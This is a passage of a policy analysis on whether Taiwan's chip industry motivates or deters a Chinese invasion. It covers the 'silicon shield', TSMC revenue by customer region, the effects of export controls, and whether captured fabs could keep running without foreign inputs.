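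Taiwanese specialists mostly doubt that chips are Beijing's main reason for wanting Taiwan. Chien-Huei Wu of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, told the magazine Domino Theory that China would invade for "national pride, not for TSMC". The same article cites Mark Liu, who as chairman of TSMC said that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade nor stop it from invading. Liu had a business to protect from politics, so he had reason to say this whether or not it was true. But he was also denying that TSMC kept Taiwan safe, which was less flattering to his company.

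Researchers who survey public opinion in China mostly ask whether people support force, and seldom why. The political scientists Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li ran the online survey of 2020 and 2021 in which 55 per cent of respondents supported a full-scale war for unification. They offered respondents a range of policies, from economic sanctions to invasion, and only about 1 per cent accepted war and rejected everything else. Nationalism and beliefs about what other people thought best explained support for the harsher policies, which fits a political motive. But ordinary citizens may never have thought about who controls advanced chips, while the people who would decide on a war certainly have.

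### The case that chips matter more than Beijing admits

Asked in a teleconference about a possible invasion date, however, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that lecturers and public officials in China had suggested that Taiwan's dominance in chips was even more reason to invade. Taipei Times' *'Silicon shield' not enough* reports the remark without naming the Chinese speakers or saying when they spoke, so readers can't check how senior they were or what conditions they attached. Chen's speech shows that some people in China do make this argument. Pottinger has long argued for a harder line on China, but he has also followed Chinese-language debate more closely than most American officials.

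His former superior Robert O'Brien went further, telling a conference in November 2022 that if China took the fabs intact, it would have a greater monopoly over chips than OPEC has over oil, according to Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. This is an American's estimate of the fabs' value to China. Beijing could share it, but it depends on the factories working after a conquest, and O'Brien added that he did not think the United States would ever let China take them intact.

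Military geography gives Beijing another reason to want Taiwan. In *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook published in English in 2005, officers at China's Academy of Military Science warned that losing Taiwan would leave China shut in behind the first island chain, the line of islands that runs south from Japan. With bases on Taiwan's east coast, Chinese submarines could reach deep water directly. This makes Taiwan valuable to China's armed forces whatever it manufactures. Official talk of national rejuvenation does conceal harder interests, but this strategic motive makes chips a smaller part of Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan.

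The newest argument is that AI has changed the island's value since 2023 by strengthening the disruption motive that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe. Chen's speech and the denial about TSMC both predate the AI boom. They are about owning the factories, so they don't address the motive of making America lose them.

### How much Chinese leaders expect from AI

China's government has called AI a strategic technology at least since its 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese military writers expect AI to transform command and weapons, a change they call "intelligentised" warfare. In April 2025, at a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders, Xi called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software.

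None of that shows a belief that AI will soon decide who dominates the world, the belief RAND's researchers thought would make a preventive attack most likely. At the same Politburo session, Xi stressed practical applications, and official plans since have set targets for spreading AI through industry and public services. In July 2025 he asked local leaders whether every province needed to build up AI, computing power and electric cars. He would have worried less about overinvestment if he had expected a decisive race to end within a few years.

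Some Chinese company heads do talk about AI in those terms. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that human-level AI was certain and only a step towards superintelligence. But Alibaba buys and rents out computing power, and Wu does not decide whether China goes to war.

Beijing's decision to restrict imports of the H200 is better evidence of its priorities than any speech, because it required a sacrifice. Leaders who thought the next two years of AI would settle the contest with America would have wanted every processor they could get. Beijing was evidently willing to give up some computing power now to depend less on the United States later. Kuanchu Chou, a political economist at National Chengchi University in Taipei, had told Domino Theory before the H200 dispute that China wants self-sufficiency more than the most advanced technology.

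Another possible explanation for the restriction is that Chinese leaders consider AI too important to rely on a rival for it. That would fit either a slow race or a fast one. The restriction is also evidence only of what Beijing believed at the time. Models have improved a great deal in 2026, and outsiders know very little about how the Politburo has reacted.

China is also trying to get Taiwan's chip expertise without a war. DW (2026) reported in April that Taiwan's National Security Bureau accused China of luring away the island's semiconductor engineers. Recruiting people who know how to run advanced fabs gives China part of what it would gain by capturing one, without the risk.

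### How large a part chips play

China's leaders would almost certainly want Taiwan even if it made no chips. Their claim to the island is older than its chip industry, and they have kept giving the same reasons for it as Taiwan's exports have changed. If Washington offered China unlimited Nvidia chips and EUV machines in return for recognising Taiwan's independence, no Chinese leader could accept, and the Anti-Secession Law would require the government to refuse.

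The wish to own the fabs very likely adds little to Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan. The only evidence that people with power in Beijing want to capture them is one conditional speech by an economist and some second-hand reports. The wish to stop the fabs from supplying America is harder to judge, because it depends on beliefs about AI that the leadership has not revealed and that may be changing. On present evidence, it is probably small too. Chips might account for a tenth of what China's leaders would expect to gain from an attack, and quite possibly much less, though this figure is a judgement, not a measurement. Raising it to half would require assuming that they think AI will soon bring lasting dominance and that halting chip production in Taiwan would keep America from reaching it.

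Chips could also raise N itself. The White Paper lists stopping foreign "containment" among the purposes of unification, and Beijing regards the chip controls as containment. When Taiwan blacklists Huawei or drafts a law to enforce American export rules, it gives Chinese leaders another example of Taiwan serving a foreign power. They could resent that even if they had all the processors they needed. This effect does not depend on the fabs surviving an invasion or on AI proving decisive, and it would grow with each Taiwanese measure that Beijing could portray as siding with America.

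## Measure what the controls have done to the "silicon shield"

Even if chips add little to Beijing's desire for Taiwan, the prospect of losing them could still make it hesitate. The "silicon shield" is the idea that this loss, and the loss America would suffer, help keep the island safe. The journalist Craig Addison introduced the phrase in a 2000 newspaper article and expanded it into a 2001 book, *Silicon Shield*. He compared Taiwan's factories, which then made computer parts as well as chips, to Kuwait's oil, over which the United States had gone to war ten years earlier. Domino Theory credits Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, with popularizing the idea in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article.

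The silicon shield is the idea that China will hold back from attacking Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that America will defend Taiwan because it needs them too. In the decision rule, losing access to the chips is part of C, China's cost of attacking. America's need for them also raises C, because it makes a war with the United States more likely, and it lowers p, the chance that the attack succeeds. If chip controls stop a Chinese company from buying a chip and an American company buys it instead, China has less to lose in a war and America has more, so the controls can weaken one part of the shield while strengthening the other.

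Most of the experts Domino Theory interviewed in 2024 thought China's half of the silicon shield argument was out of date. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, said it had been more accurate in 2000, when China needed Taiwan's help to build a technology industry and TSMC wanted China's cheap labour, tax breaks and growing market. Judging by the trade figures, these experts seem to have dismissed it too quickly.

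### What China still buys

Taiwan supplies about 36 per cent of China's imported chips, according to Domino Theory, and CFR puts those imports at over $400 billion a year. That would mean China buys about $144 billion worth of chips from Taiwan a year.

That is a reasonable estimate of the trade just before the AI chip controls began in October 2022, but may be a poor guide to the trade now. Journalists were already quoting the 36 per cent share, for imports in 2021, in the summer of 2022, and CFR's total also fits those years. Writers who use these numbers to show how strong the shield is today are relying on data from before the controls could have weakened it.

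Evidence about China's behaviour goes out of date in the same way. In GZERO Media's *Will a “silicon shield” help protect Taiwan?*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that China was trying to keep up its business with TSMC and avoid harming Taiwan's chip industry. Beijing had just banned exports of natural sand to Taiwan to punish it for receiving Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The ban did not hurt Taiwan's chipmakers, which use high-purity quartz, mostly from the United States. Sparing them was a good sign of restraint in 2022, when Chinese companies that were not on an American blacklist could still order almost any chip from TSMC.

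The controls block powerful AI chips and advanced chips ordered by unapproved designers or blacklisted companies, but China can still get most other chips, including those for phones, laptops, cars, televisions and network equipment. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, designs the main processors for many Chinese phones. Some of the chips China can still get are very advanced. In May 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi launched a processor that it designed itself and that TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process.

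China also imports chips that foreign companies order. Apple, for example, has TSMC make its iPhone processors and sends most of them to assembly plants in China. The finished phones are often exported, so the import figures overstate how many Taiwanese chips Chinese people and companies use. But the assembly plants employ Chinese workers and earn export income, and they would stop production if the chips stopped arriving.

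### TSMC's Chinese customers

TSMC's accounts show the change over time more clearly. The company sorts its revenue by where its customers are headquartered, so it counts Apple's orders as North American wherever the chips go. The amounts in brackets below are in billions of New Taiwan dollars and are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Year | TSMC's total revenue | From Chinese customers | From North American customers |
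|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,070 | 20% (214) | 60% (642) |
| 2020 | 1,339 | 17% (228) | 62% (830) |
| 2025 | 3,809 | 9% (343) | 75% (2,857) |

The shares for 2019 and 2020 come from TSMC's annual reports, and those for 2025 from *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*, a page on the financial data site Stock Analysis. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell by more than half in six years, but Chinese customers spent about 60 per cent more in 2025 than in 2019 because total revenue more than tripled, reaching the NT$3,809 billion that TSMC (2026) announced in January. They spent NT$343 billion in 2025, or about US$11 billion.

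China's share of TSMC's revenue fell mainly because TSMC lost Huawei. Washington tightened its rules against Huawei in May and August 2020, and TSMC stopped shipping to it on 14 September, the Taipei Times reported. One unnamed customer provided 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, or NT$153 billion according to TSMC, and analysts think it was Huawei. If they are right, all other Chinese customers spent about NT$61 billion that year. In 2025, with Huawei barred, Chinese customers spent five or six times that amount.

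China's share was already down to about 10 per cent in 2021, a year before the AI chip controls began, so those controls can't explain most of the fall. The controls may well have slowed sales growth since then. TSMC has also raised its prices, so Chinese customers are not getting five or six times as many chips.

Some of this business would not depend on shipments across the Strait. TSMC's fabs in Nanjing and Shanghai, which make mature chips, earned a net profit of about NT$39 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026). Beijing could expect to keep these fabs in a war, though they would probably lose support from Taiwan.

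### What losing AI chips takes away

Nvidia's sales of licensed chips give a low estimate of AI chips' share of China's trade with Taiwan. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At that rate, annual sales would be just under $10 billion, or about 7 per cent of the $144 billion.

A better estimate would include the chips that China would buy without the controls. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the Chinese market could have been worth about $50 billion to the company that year. If China would have bought $50 billion of AI chips on top of the $144 billion of other chips, the controls removed about 26 per cent of its stake. Demand for AI chips has grown a great deal since then. If China would now buy $100 billion of them a year, the share removed would be about 41 per cent.

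These calculations mix figures from different years, and some of Nvidia's price pays for American design and South Korean memory. But on these figures China still has more than half of its stake, although McKinney and Harris predicted that the controls would soon leave it with nothing to lose.

Money is an imperfect measure of that stake, because some chips are much easier to replace than others. A missing one-dollar chip can stop a car factory, but China makes mature chips in large quantities and could replace many of Taiwan's within months or a few years. Leading-edge phone and laptop processors would be much harder to replace. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) attributes 77 per cent of the company's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to processes of 7 nanometres or finer, but does not break this down by customers' nationality. The part of China's stake that would be hard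 to replace is therefore smaller than the trade figures suggest, by an unknown amount.

If China's leaders think AI will decide which country is stronger, AI chips could also matter to them far more than the price implies. In that case, the controls would have removed the most important part of China's stake in Taiwan's chip industry. Beijing's decision to restrict imports of the H200 is evidence that its leaders don't value the chips that highly, though it isn't decisive.

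### Self-sufficiency before and after the controls

The controls can also shrink China's stake indirectly. A Chinese company that can't rely on foreign chips has a reason to buy Chinese ones, even if they are worse, and its orders help Chinese chipmakers improve. As those chipmakers improve, other companies switch to them too, including some that could still legally buy from Taiwan.

How far this has gone depends on China's self-sufficiency rate, the share of its chip demand that factories in China meet. CFR puts the rate at about 16 per cent, close to an estimate for 2021 by the market research firm IC Insights. That estimate included chips made in China by foreign companies, and Chinese-owned companies made less than half of the chips counted. Most analysts' estimates for 2023 and 2024 were a little under a quarter.

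Trade figures for 2026 suggest that the industry has grown quickly since. *China's semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China exported $256.75 billion worth of chips from January to August, up 103.9 per cent on a year earlier. This total does not measure self-sufficiency. It includes chips from foreign-owned factories in China, and a worldwide shortage of memory chips pushed up prices. A country can also export many memory chips and still depend on Taiwan for processors.

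Suppose that China's self-sufficiency rose from 16 to 30 per cent and that Taiwan lost sales in proportion to other foreign suppliers. Imports would then meet 70 per cent of Chinese demand instead of 84 per cent, and China's purchases from Taiwan would fall by a sixth, from $144 billion to $120 billion. If total demand grew by a fifth at the same time, they would stay at $144 billion. So self-sufficiency can rise for years without reducing the value of what China buys from Taiwan, although each purchase becomes easier to replace.

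Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. China set up a national fund to invest in chipmakers in 2014. In 2015, its planners set targets of 40 per cent self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025, long before Washington restricted AI chips or cut off Huawei. On this view, the controls did not create China's goal, and the limits on chipmaking machines have made it harder to reach.

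The policy predates the controls, but the controls may still have affected it. Plans and subsidies had not persuaded Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips while they could still buy better ones abroad, and China missed its 2020 target by a wide margin. After 2020 these companies had to worry that Washington might cut them off next, which gave them a stronger reason to switch than any official target. The controls have probably sped up the move to Chinese chips where Chinese factories can make them, and slowed it at the leading edge, where the factories lack the necessary machines. If so, China would be least dependent on Taiwan for the chips that were already easiest to replace.

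The indirect effect would also be hard to reverse. Even if Washington lifted the chip controls, Chinese companies would remember that it had imposed them. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 are a sign of this.

### Whether chips commit America to Taiwan's defence

America's stake in Taiwan's chips has grown much faster than China's. North American customers spent more than four times as much at TSMC in 2025 as in 2019. Most of the increase came from the AI boom, though the controls may have added a little by leaving more of TSMC's capacity for American buyers. In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, the political scientist Roger Liu cites American estimates that Taiwan supplies over 90 per cent of US imports of advanced logic chips. TSMC also makes chips for the F-35 fighter and other American weapons.

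Taiwan's government wants Washington to see the island's role in AI as a reason to defend it. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the United States needed Taiwan to win its AI contest with China, and called the island an "indispensable" partner. The State Department's reply, as quoted in Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026), praised Taiwan as a trading partner and a democracy and welcomed TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in America, but did not promise to defend the island.

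Lyle Goldstein, of the think tank Defense Priorities, thinks chips should not create such a promise. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) argues that guarding TSMC's factories in Taiwan "cannot constitute a rationale for US military intervention". He thinks America should not risk war with a nuclear-armed and highly motivated China over interests that are secondary for most Americans.

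Goldstein's argument is about what America should do. It is compatible with the shield working, because he worries that chips might draw America into a war over Taiwan. But if views like his became common in Washington, Chinese leaders could see that and would have less reason to expect America to fight, and America's half of the shield depends on that expectation.

Other critics say chips were never the main reason for America's interest in Taiwan. Chien-Huei Wu, of Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that Washington cares about Taiwan because it wants to keep its global leadership. If China held Taiwan, it would directly confront Japan, which has a defence treaty with the United States, and American promises to other democracies would look less reliable. History supports Wu, because the United States acted to protect Taiwan before TSMC made the world's best chips. Harry Truman sent the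 Seventh Fleet into the Strait in 1950, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, and Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996.

This shows that America can care about Taiwan without needing its chips. But chips could still have a marginal effect on America's decision, just as they could on Beijing's despite China's old claim to the island. The prospect of American AI companies losing their supply might sway a president who was undecided about intervening. But the president would also have to consider that fighting around the island could stop the fabs whichever side won.

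Domino Theory cites arms sales as a sign that chips do help Taiwan win US support. The US government notified Congress of at least 41 arms sales to Taiwan between 2017, when talks about a TSMC plant in Arizona began, and 2024, compared with 27 in the previous decade. This is weak evidence, because over the same years China was putting more military pressure on Taiwan and Washington was becoming more hostile to Beijing. The count also doesn't account for the size of the sales.

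### What moving fabs to Arizona changes

If America defends Taiwan partly for its chips, making them in America should weaken its reason to do so. In October 2026 Donald Trump told a rally in Arizona that the United States would soon have 50 per cent of the world's chip capacity, according to Cheng (2026), in the Chinese-language edition of Global Times. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that chips were made in Taiwan, which was "really too far" from America. Cheng also quotes Tseng Hsien-ying, a Taipei city councillor and former TSMC engineer, who fears that the loss of money, staff, technology and orders could gradually weaken the shield within two to five years. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in printing such fears, and Cheng doesn't say where Tseng expressed them.

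TSMC's building plans suggest a slower change. The company has committed $265 billion to the United States, but it also plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, against five or six abroad, according to Wallstreetcn's account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call. Its second Arizona fab will not start volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said he didn't know how Trump had calculated his 50 per cent figure. Kung expected Taiwan to still make 70 to 80 per cent of the world's chips in 2035, which makes sense only if he meant advanced chips.

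Some people think the American plants strengthen the shield. Liu describes a view in Taiwan that the plants secure American support. Goldstein agrees that they could, which is why he calls the investment something like "a large bribe". A company that employs thousands of Americans has supporters in Congress, and its American fabs still rely on engineers and research in Taiwan. The argument would be weaker if those fabs could run alone, so Taiwanese science officials want to keep the most advanced research at home.

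The export controls have little to do with any weakening of America's half of the shield. TSMC is building in Arizona because of American subsidies, tariffs and customers, and it could have done so even if China had been free to buy every chip Nvidia made.

The move to Arizona could reduce the risk of war for a while. If Beijing expects America to care less about Taiwan once America has its own fabs, Beijing has a reason to wait until then. In the decision rule, S rises now because a later attack looks easier. The danger would come in the 2030s if American interest faded and no other deterrent replaced it.

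### What people in Taiwan believe

Public opinion in Taiwan is harder to establish than the views of its politicians and executives. Domino Theory reported in 2024 that the public was split over the shield and over whether TSMC's expansion abroad weakened it, but gave no poll figures. A useful poll would ask separately whether chips restrain China and whether they would bring American help, since people may believe only one of these.

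People who work on the subject hold more mixed views than simple belief or scepticism about the silicon shield. Kristy Hsu, of the Chung-hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, said most Taiwanese saw "chip diplomacy" as the reason for growing support from Japan, America and Europe. Jason Hsu wanted Taiwan to use its chips to bargain for a trade agreement, but he also thought talk of a silicon shield hurt TMSC's business, because people now read a political meaning into everything the company does.

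Belief in the shield would do harm if it led Taiwan to spend less on defending itself. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reports that David Feith, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's place in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. Feith still thought it would be worrying if the island underinvested in asymmetric defence, meaning cheap weapons such as mines, drones and mobile missiles that a small force can use against a large one.

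## Test whether China could run captured chip factories

If an invasion succeeded, China would own the world's most advanced chip factories but would still have to run them. In the decision rule, F is the value of the captured fabs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, put that value near zero in a CNN interview in August 2022. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he said, as NBC Bay Area reported. He said the fabs need a "real-time connection with the outside world" for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and diagnosis, so an invasion would leave them "not operable".

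Whether Liu was right depends on how long a fab can run without each thing it needs, and on which of those things China could supply.

### What a leading-edge fab needs

| Input | Main source | How long a fab could run without new supplies | Could China provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and parts for EUV machines | ASML | Probably weeks to a few months, with falling output | No |
| Service and parts for other machines | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Months to years, depending on spare parts | Partly |
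| Advanced photoresist | Japan | Three to six months | Not yet for the newest processes |
| Helium | United States, Qatar | Six weeks to several months | Partly, with Russian help |
| Rare earths | China | One to two years | Yes |
| Design software and new designs | Mostly American firms | Indefinitely, for chips already in production | Partly |
| Electricity | Taiwanese power stations burning imported fuel | Hours at most | Yes, once the fighting stopped |
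| Experienced engineers | Taiwan and foreign suppliers | Days | Only a few |

The times for machines, electricity and engineers are rough judgements, because companies publish very little about them.

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so crews must regularly clean or replace parts. In a 2022 ChinaTalk interview, *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association said ASML kept teams of engineers next to TSMC's fabs. He did not expect ASML to continue sending them after an invasion.

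ASML may also be able to switch the machines off remotely. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the company had assured Dutch officials it could do this to EUV machines if China invaded. Pham and Scholten call the system a "kill switch" and conclude that an invader would get "factories that produce nothing". But neither ASML nor TSMC has publicly explained how it works. China could block the shut-off by cutting Taiwan's undersea cables if it needs a signal from the Netherlands, but cutting them would switch the machines off if they only run while ASML keeps renewing an authorisation. Chinese engineers might eventually get round a software lock, but they would still need ASML's parts.

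American machines are nearly as important. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Washington could stop the fabs just by barring Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supporting them. These firms make the tools that deposit very thin layers on wafers and find tiny defects.

This kind of ban has not always worked against China's own fabs. In October 2022 American toolmakers withdrew their staff from SMIC and from YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. Both companies kept producing and have since expanded. They had spare parts, experienced crews and processes that already worked, and ASML kept servicing its older machines in China. Fujian Jinhua, a new memory maker without those advantages, nearly halted within months of being blacklisted in 2018. A captured TSMC fab would have working processes, but would have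 experienced crews only if they cooperated.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive film that coats the wafer, is a firmer limit. The best grades keep for only three to six months, according to TrendForce (2025), so a fab can hardly stockpile them. A temporary pause in deliveries from Japan's Shin-Etsu in 2021 reportedly hurt SMIC's efficiency. War in the Middle East threatened the supply again in 2026 by cutting off a raw material for the solvents in photoresist. TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage* (2026) put chipmakers' stocks at several months and said that American substitutes might help keep production going for about six months. Chipmakers also need about a year to test and approve a changed material, and longer for the newest processes. So even if a Chinese company had a suitable photoresist ready on the day of the invasion, the most advanced lines could be idle for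 six months or more.

TSMC has brought some of this supply to the island. In *A Responsible Purchaser*, TSMC says it helped set up Taiwan's first factory for EUV photoresist. An invader could capture that factory too, though it probably depends on Japanese ingredients and staff.

Helium, which fabs use for cooling, is a much weaker obstacle. TrendForce reported in March 2026 that TSMC had more than two months' stock. Tom's Hardware cites a consultant who thinks chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth, and a Taiwanese think-tank director who says TSMC has "several months". These estimates may not measure the same thing. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. If two months' stock means enough to cover all the helium the fabs use in that time, not just what they buy, recycling would make it last ten to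 twenty months.

The war cut off about a third of the world's helium, but chip production carried on almost as normal. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, credit large stocks, suppliers in several countries and the chipmakers' ability to outbid other buyers. That is a good reason to doubt that a fab will stop as soon as any one input runs short. An occupied TSMC would be in a worse position, because it couldn't outbid anyone for goods that the seller's government had embargoed. But it could turn to Russia, which has one of the world's three big helium storage caverns.

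A Chinese takeover would solve a supply problem for some materials. Zuhair reports in *TSMC Official Claim ‘Rare Earths’ Supply Chain Is Steady In The Shorter-Term* that TSMC has enough rare earths for one to two years. The company worries about Chinese restrictions on rare earths, which would presumably end if China owned the fabs.

An occupier could keep printing existing chips without design software, because TSMC turns each finished design into a set of masks, plates whose patterns the machines project onto wafers. Anyone holding the masks for an Nvidia processor could go on printing it without Nvidia's permission for as long as the masks and machines lasted. They would still need South Korean memory to package with it, and Nvidia would not send its next design. Huawei and other Chinese firms could supply designs, but adapting one to TSMC's process takes many months and the help of TSMC's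 engineers.

Power would be a problem mainly during the war. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and about a third of its natural gas came from Qatar until the fighting in the Middle East, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*. China could ship in fuel after a conquest, but by then a blackout might already have ruined the wafers in production and damaged the machines. A US congressional commission, quoted by Defense Priorities, expected repairs after an uncontrolled shutdown to take months or years.

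The engineers would be the hardest to replace. Breckenfeld said that Ukraine would still have farmland and gas if everyone left, whereas "Taiwan's value is its workforce". The policy researcher Hassan Khan, interviewed with him, thought that many Taiwanese would find it difficult to leave, but that suppliers' foreign staff would go and take their expertise to other countries. Occupiers can force people to come to work, but it is harder to make them find out why wafers are failing, especially if they want production to fail.

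### The "hollow prize" and the chain of suppliers

Christopher McCallion made the best-known version of this argument in a paper for Defense Priorities, first published on 5 October 2022, two days before Washington introduced the chip controls. He called Taiwan's captured factories a "hollow prize". An industry study he cites found at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, most of them in the United States or allied countries. McCallion also noted that China was still spending heavily on its own chip industry and luring away Taiwanese engineers, which he took as a sign that it did not plan to get the technology by conquest any time soon.

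McCallion conflates the claim that captured fabs would stop running with the claim that they would soon fall behind competitors that could still buy new equipment. These claims need different evidence. The second is almost certainly true, but the fabs would still be valuable if China could keep them running, even without ever improving them, because TSMC's present lines are years ahead of SMIC's. His conclusion that China would gain little therefore depends on the fabs stopping, which is likely for the lines that use EUV and much less certain for the rest.

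Pham and Scholten use the same dependence to build a general theory of why some trade prevents war. They argue that an invader can seize and use an oil field or farmland, but not a supply chain spread over many countries. TSMC needs ASML's machines, which need lasers from the German firm Trumpf and mirrors from Zeiss. They call this arrangement the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields.

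Their academic article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), tests the theory on international crises in general and examines Taiwan's chip industry as a case study. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which codes each crisis for a set of conditions and looks for combinations that regularly go with an outcome, in this case whether the crisis escalated. The article concludes that complex supply chains "on the whole" make peace more likely and that moving production home can unintentionally harm peace.

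This kind of comparison can reveal a pattern, but it is only modest evidence about causes. Suppose that 18 of 20 crises between countries with complex shared supply chains ended without fighting. If 90 per cent of all other crises also ended without fighting, the supply chains made no apparent difference. Countries that share such chains also tend to be rich and to have allies in common, and companies prefer to build factories where they already expect peace. Both could make supply chains seem to prevent more fighting than they do. But comparing only crises leaves out any dispute that trade kept from becoming a crisis, which would make the effect look too small.

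The general pattern also provides little evidence about fabs, because no country has ever captured a leading-edge one. The case study makes the mechanism plausible, and the list of inputs above supports it, but neither shows how much weight Chinese leaders give it.

The theory combines a low F, because captured fabs won't run, with a high C, because war would cut China off from foreign supplies. Liu made both points in his interview, and according to the Taipei Times, he also warned that China would suddenly lose its "most advanced component supply". Because of export controls, China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. This makes TSMC's fabs harder for China to run, but it also means Washington can't threaten to withhold the machines.

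All these arguments assume that the suppliers would stay united after an invasion, despite great pressure not to. Their countries would be desperately short of chips, and Beijing could offer to restart deliveries in return for parts and service. ASML and the American toolmakers would have lost one of their biggest customers. Governments would probably keep the embargo after a bloody invasion with American casualties. If Taiwan had surrendered under pressure with little loss of life, some might decide they needed the chips more than they needed to punish China. Pham and Scholten recognise part of this danger when they warn that the testudo would break if Europe and America fell out.

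### Threatening to destroy the fabs

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan and the United States plan a "targeted scorched-earth strategy", with TSMC's factories as the main target, rather than rely on suppliers to keep China from running them. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole under a broken nest.

Beijing might not believe a threat by Taiwan to destroy its own chip factories, because after a Chinese victory Taiwan's people would still have to live on the island and would want their biggest employer intact. McKinney and Harris therefore suggest a mechanism that would start automatically once an invasion was confirmed. America and its allies would announce plans to evacuate the engineers and prepare sanctions on chip exports to China. Taiwan would also plan missile strikes on mainland fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai. They cite the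 precedent of Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War.

They expected the loss of TSMC to reduce F and also to halt China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war. By the estimate they cite, China made only 6 per cent of the chips it used in 2020. Alongside the threat, they proposed that Washington reassure China by stating clearly that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

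Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied in the same journal in 2022. Roger Cliff (2022), a researcher at the Army War College, summarised the reply in a podcast also titled *Broken Nest*. Chan thought the reassurances were already American policy, and that losing the chip industry would add little to the enormous damage any war over Taiwan would do to China's economy. He wanted to deter Beijing by showing that its invasion force would be destroyed.

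Cliff mostly agreed about the economics. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 per cent of its economy, and would probably stop in a war. He also argued that China already had nearly all the material benefits of unification, because trade and investment across the Strait were almost unrestricted. That was true of most industries in March 2022, but it stopped being true of AI chips seven months later. Cliff still saw some merit in the proposal, because anything that made an attack more damaging to China would help to deter it.

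In October 2022 Bloomberg, citing an unnamed American official, reported on a White House contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants in the worst case. Chen Ming-tong, head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, denied that any such plan was being prepared, according to Taiwan News. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that even if China got hold of the "golden hen", it would lay no golden eggs. He told parliament that destroying the plants was unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's, Tom's Hardware reported.

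In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, suggested telling China that America would "blow up TSMC" if it invaded Taiwan. According to Taiwan News, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, answered that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks such talk helps Beijing. Chinese state media had already spread stories about an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and people who believe them may be less willing to fight alongside the United States.

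That same month, Elbridge Colby, a defence strategist who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, took the opposite view. He wrote on social media that letting China have TSMC intact would be insane and that the decision was not Taiwan's alone, according to Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*. Colby was a private citizen at the time, and Washington has not adopted his view as public policy. But Chinese planners have probably noticed that someone with that view later held a senior post, and they can't count on finding the fabs undamaged.

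An automatic trigger would be very dangerous, because a false alarm, a hacked sensor or a landing on one small outlying island could needlessly destroy Taiwan's most important industry. Destroying the fabs does have one advantage over leaving them without supplies, which is that Chinese engineers could take apart and study an EUV machine that had only been switched off.

### What China could use anyway

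Studying the machines is one of several ways in which fabs that never reopened could still be worth something to China.

TSMC has about half of all the EUV machines ASML has sold, while no Chinese company has one in production. Chinese engineers could measure every part of the captured machines and strip some to keep others running. This would save them time, but having a mirror wouldn't show them how Zeiss polishes it to within a fraction of a nanometre. They could also build a prototype using parts from captured machines, but a factory would need those parts in large numbers.

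Taiwan's mature fabs, owned by companies such as TSMC and UMC, would be easier to restart because they don't use EUV and Chinese companies already run similar lines. Because of that similarity, these fabs would add little that China can't build itself, and they couldn't make competitive AI chips.

China would also capture finished chips and partly finished wafers. Each wafer takes so long to process that the lines hold about three months' output. Most of these wafers would be ruined if the lines stopped suddenly. The finished AI chips in warehouses and packaging plants could be worth billions of dollars, but they would be a one-time gain.

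TSMC's engineers might be worth more to China in the long run than the buildings. Even a few hundred who understood the newest processes could help SMIC avoid years of mistakes. But China can already hire some of them, and an invasion would drive many of the others abroad.

### China's own machines

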